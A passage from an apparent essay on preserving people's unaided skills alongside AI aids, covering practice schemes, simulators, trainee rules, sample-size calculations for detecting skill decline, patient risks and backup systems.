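| Ten reviewers who never use AI | 400 for those ten, none for the rest | 9,200 |

Working without the AI one day a month reduces the team's output by 4%. Having reviewers decide one case in 20 before they see the AI's answer reduces output by 20%, because each of those cases takes six times as long as usual. But the second approach gives reviewers four times as much practice, and the AI can catch their mistakes.

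### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes people do the reasoning themselves and gives them something to compare that answer with. This matters most when the AI is wrong. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. A student who had already reached a diagnosis might be more likely to notice that the AI's explanation conflicted with it, but could still abandon a correct answer.

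The decisions people make before seeing the AI's answer also form a record of unaided performance, so the organisation can track skill without separate tests. But that record is only useful if people try. Someone who knows that the AI will catch their mistakes may guess, then wait for its answer. An organisation could discourage this by scoring the initial decisions, or by withholding the AI's answer in a few randomly chosen cases.

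We lack evidence that this arrangement preserves skill over years, and the logic-puzzle experiment offers only weak support over a much shorter time. Giving people feedback on how they use the AI takes fewer resources, and it reduced requests for complete answers in Maier's experiment.

Some work doesn't allow a separate first judgment. In a colonoscopy, a doctor would have to inspect each section of the bowel without the software and then again with it on, which would lengthen the procedure for every patient. A radiologist can more easily record an opinion on a still image before revealing the AI's marks.

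### A reserve of people who keep the skill

An organisation can also ask a small group of staff to do most of their work without the aid. They get far more practice than colleagues who work unaided once a month. They can also teach others and serve as a comparison group, which most of the studies of pilots and doctors lacked.

A reserve can't replace the whole team. The ten unaided reviewers in the table can handle 200 cases a day, or 2% of the normal load. That would be enough if only 2% of cases were urgent and someone could pick them out. If a fifth were urgent, the organisation would need 100 unaided reviewers. The reserve also shrinks through turnover unless some newcomers join it, and ambitious staff may avoid it because the work is slower and gives them less experience with AI.

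The US Navy's experience with celestial navigation shows why it helps if some people keep practicing a skill after technology replaces it. Navigators use a sextant to measure the angles of the sun and stars above the horizon, then work out the ship's position from the exact time and published tables. Once satellite navigation was dependable, this seemed unnecessary. The Naval Academy stopped teaching it in the late 1990s, and the Navy ended training in the fleet in 2006, as Tim Prudente reported in the *Capital Gazette* in 2015. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy began teaching it again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation.

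The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation because the U.S. Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped. The method was also thoroughly documented, and the stars' positions are as predictable as ever. A company that stops training people to judge insurance claims may find that skill harder to restore, since much of what its assessors know may be unwritten and the kinds of fraud they look for keep changing.

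Reintroducing a course is only the first step towards regaining a skill. It doesn't show how many officers could find their position on a moving ship, or how accurately, years after a few hours of lessons. The Navy's choice makes most sense as insurance, because a sextant doesn't depend on satellites or electricity, and a ship far from land can usually tolerate a less precise position.

### Simulator practice on rare failures

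Routine unaided work rarely exposes people to the failures that matter most. A pilot may go a whole career without losing every airspeed reading, and a claims reviewer may never see the AI give the same wrong answer to hundreds of similar cases. An organisation can create these failures in a simulator without endangering anyone.

Such practice helps little if people learn only the exercise. Familiar exercises didn't help Casner's pilots with new instrument faults or prepare the Air France copilots for an unexpected stall. Instructors therefore need to vary the fault and its timing, and sometimes run a session in which nothing fails.

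Simulators also leave out some of the difficulty of flying. In the talk Halldale reported, Advani called them forgiving and noted that they lack real weather, fatigue and surprise. He wanted pilots to practise on ordinary flights too, partly to build confidence.

For office work, a simulator can be as simple as a set of old cases with known answers. Staff could work through them with the AI switched off, or with some of its answers deliberately changed. Airport security already does something similar during real work, when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to test whether screeners notice. This would mainly take staff time, although somebody would also have to keep the cases realistic as the work changes.

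### Teaching newcomers before they get the aid

The measures above preserve a skill that people already have. Newcomers must first acquire it, and the experiments with pupils and programmers suggest that an AI that does the whole task can hinder their learning. A hospital or firm could have trainees work unaided until they are competent and then for a little longer, since practice beyond the first perfect score makes a skill more durable.

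Tsim and colleagues object to fixed AI-free phases for a whole group of trainees, because a trainee may be ready to use AI for one task but not another, and trainees in the same year may differ. They propose that learners decide whether to use AI for each task, based on what they can already do and whether they could check the AI's work.

This is a sensible objection to a fixed schedule, but trainees may be poor judges of their own readiness. Tsim and colleagues themselves cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had taken a patient's history and examined the patient. A better compromise is for a supervisor to allow AI for each task once the trainee has passed an unaided test of it. Quick learners would then get AI early without relying on self-assessment.

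The rule would be hard to enforce. In another survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI for clinical decisions, writing or research, and almost none had received formal teaching about it. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used AI even when it was forbidden. An employer would have to test trainees under supervision and accept that they will be slower for their first months.

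Results with calculators have generally been good, which is a reason not to use AI-free periods for every skill. They are easier to justify when the aid does the whole task and people will later need the skill to check the aid's output.

### Withdrawing the aid gradually

An organisation that plans to retire an AI system can withdraw it gradually over several months instead of stopping on one day. Staff can then relearn the work while they still have help with hard cases, and managers can slow the withdrawal if errors rise. The same approach can end a trainee's reliance on hints.

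Pilots in Casner's study made more speed errors with some of the automation on than with all of it off. So it may be safer to have people handle whole cases without the aid, starting with simple ones, than to remove one function at a time.

Krakauer's model suggests that small reductions in assistance may achieve nothing, so managers should check at each stage that unaided performance is improving. Gradual withdrawal is a way to retire an aid, but it can't help in an emergency, when a system fails suddenly or becomes too dangerous to use.

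### How many cases a test needs

All these measures depend on knowing whether people's unaided skill is declining, and ordinary work gives a surprisingly weak signal. Suppose a clinic wants to detect a fall in a doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, about the size of the fall in Poland. A standard formula gives the number of unaided colonoscopies needed in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

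Here *p*₁ is 0.28 and *p*₂ is 0.22. Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The part in square brackets is 0.3732. Dividing it by 0.06² gives about 103.7, and multiplying that by 7.84 gives 813.

A doctor who does 300 colonoscopies a year, a fifth of them without AI, would need more than 13 years to complete 813 unaided procedures and as long again for the second period, by which time the result would be useless. To detect a smaller fall, from 28% to 25%, the doctor would need about 3,400 unaided procedures in each period.

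Pooling doctors' results makes the test practical. Forty-one such doctors would complete 820 unaided procedures in four months. The clinics would need more if the decline varied widely between doctors, and the pooled figure couldn't show which doctors needed help. The clinics would also need a comparison group to rule out a change in the patients as the cause of any decline.

Recorded cases are better for testing one person. Many real patients have no adenomas, so their colonoscopies reveal little about a doctor's ability to find them, whereas every test clip can contain a growth. The doctor can also see the same clips both times, which removes differences between patients. Suppose a doctor spots the growth in 85% of clips at first and 75% a year later, with 15% of all clips changing from found to missed and 5% from missed to found. About 155 clips would give an 80% chance of detecting that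 fall, even though it is proportionally smaller than the fall from 28% to 22%. A doctor could watch that many short clips in an afternoon.

The clinic would have to include clips without growths, or a doctor could score well by reporting a growth in every clip. It would also have to guard against doctors remembering the clips. It would still need pooled results or direct observation to assess how well a doctor moves the camera.

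### Asking people to explain their work

Some organisations may care more about whether people understand what the AI has produced than whether they can do the work alone. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows authors to use AI but has adopted an experimental rule for 2027 that every submission must include a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee argues in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

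Asking people to explain their work can reveal gaps in understanding that don't show in the finished product. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident whose AI-written clinical note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain its reasoning when asked. The students who built web pages with a coding agent had similar trouble answering questions about their own code.

However, an author can rehearse an AI-written script for a video, and one author's understanding is little evidence of the others'. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake. An examiner could ask what would happen if one assumption were false, or insert an error and ask the author to find it. But this takes experts' time, which is scarce when a conference receives well over a thousand papers.

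Being able to explain may be enough for someone who only checks an AI's work, but a doctor who will have to take over during an outage needs to pass a test of doing the work unaided.

### Harm to the people served meanwhile

Practising unaided on real cases can hurt the people involved. If an AI system helps doctors find more adenomas, patients examined without it are more likely to have one missed so that their doctor can maintain the skill. EASA is cautious about manual flying with passengers on board for a similar reason.

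Requiring doctors to practice without AI can cause more missed adenomas than it prevents. If AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 8 percentage points, as it did in trials, a doctor who does 15 of 300 colonoscopies a year without it would miss adenomas in about 1.2 extra patients a year. If the AI is also unavailable for ten working days a year, the doctor would do about 13 colonoscopies in that time. Even if the practice prevented the whole six-point fall in unaided detection seen in Poland, it would avoid missed adenomas in only about 0.8 of those patients.

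The case for having doctors practise colonoscopies without AI is stronger if the practice also helps them when they use AI. If it raised their detection rate with AI by half a percentage point, it would help more than one extra patient a year. Nobody has measured that effect, so the case is uncertain. Doctors could avoid this problem by practising on recorded cases, where no patient goes without AI.

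The objection is strongest when the aid clearly improves results, errors are hard to undo and nobody can check the work afterwards. It is weak when the aid mainly saves time, as with an insurance claim that someone can reopen, or when the AI reviews the person's decision before it takes effect. Choosing easy cases also reduces the risk, but people may get no practice at the hard ones.

### Stopping safely or using a second system

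Some organisations may not need people who can take over from an AI system. If a bank's loan assessment system fails, the bank can stop making decisions until engineers repair it. Applicants have to wait, but that may be better than tired staff making thousands of rushed decisions. Article 14's requirement that a system can be halted in a safe state suits this kind of work.

Stopping a system is safe only if its work can wait and it doesn't leave tasks half finished. Even a bank can pause only so long before customers suffer, so it should set that limit in advance and decide what to do when it is reached.

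A second automated system can keep the work going if the first fails, and may perform better than people who are out of practice. Suppose two systems are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down 0.01% of the time. But if a tenth of each system's downtime comes from a cause that affects both, such as a failure at a shared data centre, both will be down about 0.11% of the time, or about 11 times as long.

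Air France 447 had several airspeed probes, but they were exposed to the same ice. Pilots can work around such a fault by judging the aircraft's state from other information, such as pitch and engine thrust. A person is often a more independent backup than another sensor, even if a less accurate one.

A second system is a good fallback when it uses different data, equipment and methods, and when there is a reliable way to tell which system is wrong. Two AI models from different companies may not qualify, because they may have been trained on much of the same data. Before relying on the second system, an organisation should run both on cases with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake.
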